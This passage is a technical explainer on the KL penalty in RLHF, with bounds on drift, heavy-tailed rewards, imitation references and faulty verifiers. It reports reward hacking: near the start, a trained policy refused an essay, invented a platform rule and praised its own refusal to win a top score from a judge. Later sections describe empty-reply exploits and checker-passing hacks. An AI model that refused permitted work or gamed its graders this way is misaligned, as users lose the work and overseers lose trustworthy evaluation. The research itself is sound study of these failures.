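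Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it had not improved performance. In those runs, policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores even from the gold judge, but they did so by deceiving it. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, one policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave it 9, the top score. The researchers varied β only with the non-reasoning judge, so we don't know whether a penalty would have prevented this deception.

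The KL penalty did better in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026). They compared it with no penalty and with gradient regularization, which penalises the policy when small changes to its parameters would change the expected reward sharply. They reason that exploits are often narrow peaks in the proxy reward. An odd piece of formatting, for example, might suddenly raise a judge's score without improving the answer. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. The first two rows show how often another language model preferred the policy's response to a reference response, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

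| Source of reward | Size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 3 | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

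The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. When it was trained with a language-model judge, its accuracy fell to 1.9% without the KL penalty but rose above its starting level with it. With a rule-based check, which compares the answer with the known solution and also rewards the required format, the penalty made the smaller model worse and barely affected the larger one.

The reward-model runs all used early stopping, so the penalty's advantage there suggests that it can do more than end training sooner, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. But Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for each model, and Liu and colleagues reported a null result, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup. Gradient regularization did better than the penalty in every row, though Ackermann and colleagues note that it could steer training towards an exploit if the proxy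 reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

They also tested resetting the reference to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this just weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so two rounds at β = 1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.5. In the three-response example, the exploit goes from 0.1% to 11% in the first round and to 93% in the second. The policy moves 0.49 nats from its starting point in the first round and 1.80 in the second, but it ends up 6.21 nats from the original reference. In practice, resets worked better than any fixed β they tried when training a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Its win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62% to 78%. They attribute this to long training within each round, which settled into flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

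### Recipes without the penalty

Several recent training recipes omit the penalty when a program can check the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo omitted it to let the policy move further from its starting point, while Kimi's developers kept it because it made training more stable. The original reasons for the penalty apply less here than in RLHF, because a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, while a check against a known solution works equally well however the policy phrases its reasoning. The checker can still have faults, as in the multiplication experiment, and the penalty does not correct those even at its optimum.

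Some researchers also want to drop the penalty when the reward comes from human preferences. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping the policy near a reference can suppress valuable improvements. Their method considers a range of reward functions close to the learned one. It measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each reward function, and minimises the largest shortfall. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward, and the method uses the divergence only to measure drift and adjust how much error it allows for. Its peak gold score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

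The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning, but that limits on drift are returning as models learn to use tools on a large scale. The new limits restrict drift from the distribution that generated the training responses, usually that of a recent version of the policy, rather than from a fixed reference. They keep each updated policy close to the one that generated its training data, but they don't limit the total distance from the original model, because the reference point moves with the policy.

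## What does a small KL divergence guarantee about behaviour, and what does it not?

If the total divergence from a fixed reference, D(policy‖reference), is finite, the policy must give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. This rules out little for language models, because they give almost every string of tokens some probability. For them, the useful guarantee concerns behaviour that the reference shows rarely.

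### Rare behaviour

Suppose the reference shows some behaviour with probability ε and training raises this to a. To find the smallest divergence that makes this possible, sort all responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Summarising data cannot increase a divergence, as Kullback and Leibler proved in 1951, so the full divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the two-way summaries:

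D(policy‖reference) ≥ a ln(a/ε) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − ε))

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, uses this bound to estimate how much a model must change before it can solve problems it usually fails. The bound also applies to unwanted behaviour. A policy can reach the bound exactly by making every response in the group more likely by the same factor, so the divergence alone cannot give a stronger guarantee. The table shows the highest probability a behaviour can reach.

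| KL budget | One in a thousand under the reference | One in a million under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |

Ten nats was Ziegler and colleagues' target for their cheerful style, so divergences of this size do occur in practice.

These budgets are totals for a whole response. A budget of 10 nats averages 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens, but the policy can use it all on one token. For example, it can always open with a token that the reference would choose once in 22,000 times, which adds 10 nats, and then follow the reference exactly, which adds nothing. If that first token commits the model to an unusual kind of response, the rest of the text will be unusual too. A fixed limit per token also becomes looser as responses get longer. At 0.02 nats per token, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million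 chance under the reference can reach a probability of 18% under the policy in responses of 100 tokens, 76% at 500 and 100% at 700.

Averaging over prompts hides divergence in a similar way. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain on a given prompt takes 13.8 nats, so a policy with an average divergence of 1 nat could show the behaviour every time on 7% of prompts and match the reference on all the others.

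### How much reward a budget allows

A KL budget also limits how far the average true reward can move. Suppose the true rewards of the reference's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a budget of K nats can then raise the average by at most σ√(2K). Two nats allow a gain of up to 2 standard deviations and 8 nats allow up to 4, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for any reward with tails no heavier than a bell curve's. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof.

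We can get there from the formula for the best policy under the penalty. For any β, no policy can make its average reward minus β times its divergence larger than β ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the reference. If we measure rewards from the reference's average, β ln Z for a bell curve is σ²/(2β). So for a policy with a divergence of at most K,

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that shifts the whole bell curve up by this amount has a divergence of exactly K, so no tighter bound is possible. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the bound. If we could select on the true reward, the best of 1,000 responses would be 3.24 standard deviations above average, and the bound for its divergence of 5.9 nats is 3.44.

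The same proof with the signs reversed shows that the average true reward cannot fall by more than σ√(2K) either. This bound applies only if the bell curve also describes the rewards of the worst responses. It doesn't apply to a reference model that very occasionally produces a disastrous response, because that model's rewards have a long lower tail.

Developers can't select on the true reward, because all they have is a finite set of human comparisons. Aouad and colleagues therefore ask how much divergence a given amount of data can support. In their model, there is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The policy learns about the rewards only from M comparisons, each between two responses. They prove that

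gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log n. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when both the budget and the data are large.

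The useful divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. Beyond the useful divergence, the theorem guarantees no further gain, and with a real proxy the true reward may fall.

In their experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, used the large model to compare them in pairs, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-n selection on new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

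This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but it hardly distinguishes √(ln M) from plain ln M, which explained 99.0%. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies better by a small but statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for setting budgets only indirectly. The researchers found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do.

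### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound on reward depends on extreme rewards being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

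Their construction takes the responses that score above some very high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each of them is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. Suppose that the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and take t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. The chance of exceeding a million rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average (about 20, in fact, because the average score above the threshold is two million). The divergence is

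0.00001 × ln(0.00001/10⁻¹²) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats

where the small subtraction comes from all the other responses becoming slightly less likely. A higher threshold makes the trade even better. At t = 10¹², the policy can add at least 1,000 to the average for 0.00000003 nats. With a light tail, the threshold doesn't help. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), the same gain of 10 at t = 1,000,000 would need about 10 nats.

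If the true reward follows a bell curve under the reference, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can move its average by at most 0.017 standard deviations in either direction. The policy's responses are therefore about as good as before on average, even though its score has soared. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It is catastrophic in the sense that optimisation achieves nothing. Whether optimisation also does harm depends on what the one response in 100,000 does, and a true reward that follows a bell curve rules out a response bad enough to matter at that frequency.

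The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about training with a fixed divergence target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' controller. Once the proxy reward is very large, the policy can gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its other responses good. A bounded reward rules this problem out but can create another. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

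They also prove that the true reward under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. This happens because e^(r/β), in the formula for the best policy, splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Since the two are independent, favouring large errors doesn't prevent the policy from also favouring good responses. If both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward.

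It is a strong assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of a response's true quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that makes errors only on responses of middling quality, with errors that are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. If we select responses with ever higher scores, nearly all of them are middling ones with errors that happen to raise their scores, so the true reward stops improving. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall.

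Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, with the larger model, 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama responses roughly followed a bell curve. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but overall the evidence pointed to light tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find a worse string, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

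Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made a heavy-tailed reward by raising the proxy scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The score was much steadier when they replaced KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weighs large probability ratios more heavily. The order-2 Rényi divergence is ln Σ P²/Q. In the example with t = 1,000,000, it is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.00015 for KL.

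Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as 1/t². Their experiment used the same penalty coefficient β throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty.

### When the reference is an imitation

So far, we have assumed that we are content for the policy to behave like the reference model. But developers often trust the people who wrote the training text, and the reference model only imitates them. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the reference model without being close to those people.

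The counterexample needs only two actions, one safe and one dangerous. A trusted person always takes the safe action, and an imitator takes the dangerous one with probability 0.5%. Pretraining reduces D(person‖imitator), which is only 0.005 nats here, so the imitator looks excellent by that measure. A policy that copies the imitator has D(policy‖imitator) = 0, but D(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the dangerous action and the person never does. If D(policy‖imitator) is allowed to reach 1 nat, the policy could take the dangerous action 30% of the time.

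More training data would lower that 0.5% in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, giving more weight to shorter programs. For any such hypothesis and any simple event that has never happened, there is a rival hypothesis in which the person behaves the same way until the event and afterwards does whatever earns nearly the highest reward. The rival's program is Δ bits longer, where Δ is the length needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan.

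The two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so past data cannot favour either. The imitator must therefore give the rival at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward has a divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If the addition takes 100 bits, the total divergence is at most 69 nats, however long the agent pursues reward and however careful the people were. A larger record includes more events, so the simplest event not yet in it takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

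To test whether something similar happens in practice, they had Mixtral, an open language model, play a student in a written conversation. They trained a second copy to play the teacher, rewarding it when a small classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The original Mixtral was the reference. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either prevented the teacher from learning or became irrelevant once the teacher found a rewarding strategy. They therefore built the teacher's network so that its KL divergence from the reference could not exceed a set budget over each 256-token episode.

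With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more of these exchanges. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After that, the reference model gave continued silence a high probability, so further empty replies added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. When the episode was made longer with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

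GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text.

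The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian, and no computer can run the imitator in the theorem. The theory also assumes that strategies are simple because they are nearly optimal, whereas silence is simple whether or not it is nearly optimal. And a teacher that says nothing is a much milder failure than an agent that seizes control of its reward.

Limiting total variation distance works less well than limiting KL divergence, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 lets the policy move ten percentage points of probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the person would never take it. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues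 prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward.

They propose changing the reference instead. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. D(policy‖imitator) is then at least as large as D(policy‖person), so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody has tested this, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator both well and efficiently. The method would also need people on call, and staying close to human behaviour could prevent a system from greatly exceeding human performance.

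### Size without direction

Even with a trustworthy reference and a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the policy has improved. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training with a faulty answer-checking program that accepts some wrong answers. They point out that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not determine whether the change is for the better.

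In their idealised model of training, the reward minus the penalty never falls. If the policy starts at the reference with 60% of its answers accepted, the reward can rise by at most 0.4, so the divergence can never exceed 0.4/β, or 0.4 nats when β = 1. If half of the accepted answers are hacks, they make up 30% of all answers, and a divergence of 0.4 nats is enough for that share to rise to 73% or fall to zero.

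The KL penalty can block an improvement. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a penalty with β = 0.3 stopped training from eliminating the wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one question in 64. Accuracy was 82.1% with the penalty and 97.8% without it.

Moya and colleagues prove that no method, however clever its penalty, is guaranteed to push the policy toward correct answers rather than hacks if its only information about correctness comes from the checker. Suppose two worlds have the same checker, but the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. Training produces the same records in both worlds, so any method makes the same update. An update that reduces hacks in one world therefore reduces correct answers in the other. A method may still work on a particular task, but a guarantee needs another source of information about which answers are correct.

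They tested this with a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the checker would accept) and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct and the other 97.2% were hacks. When they also audited every accepted answer for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2% correct answers. The smallest divergence from the original mixture that allows 97.2% hacks is 1.05 nats, the same as for 97.2% correct answers.
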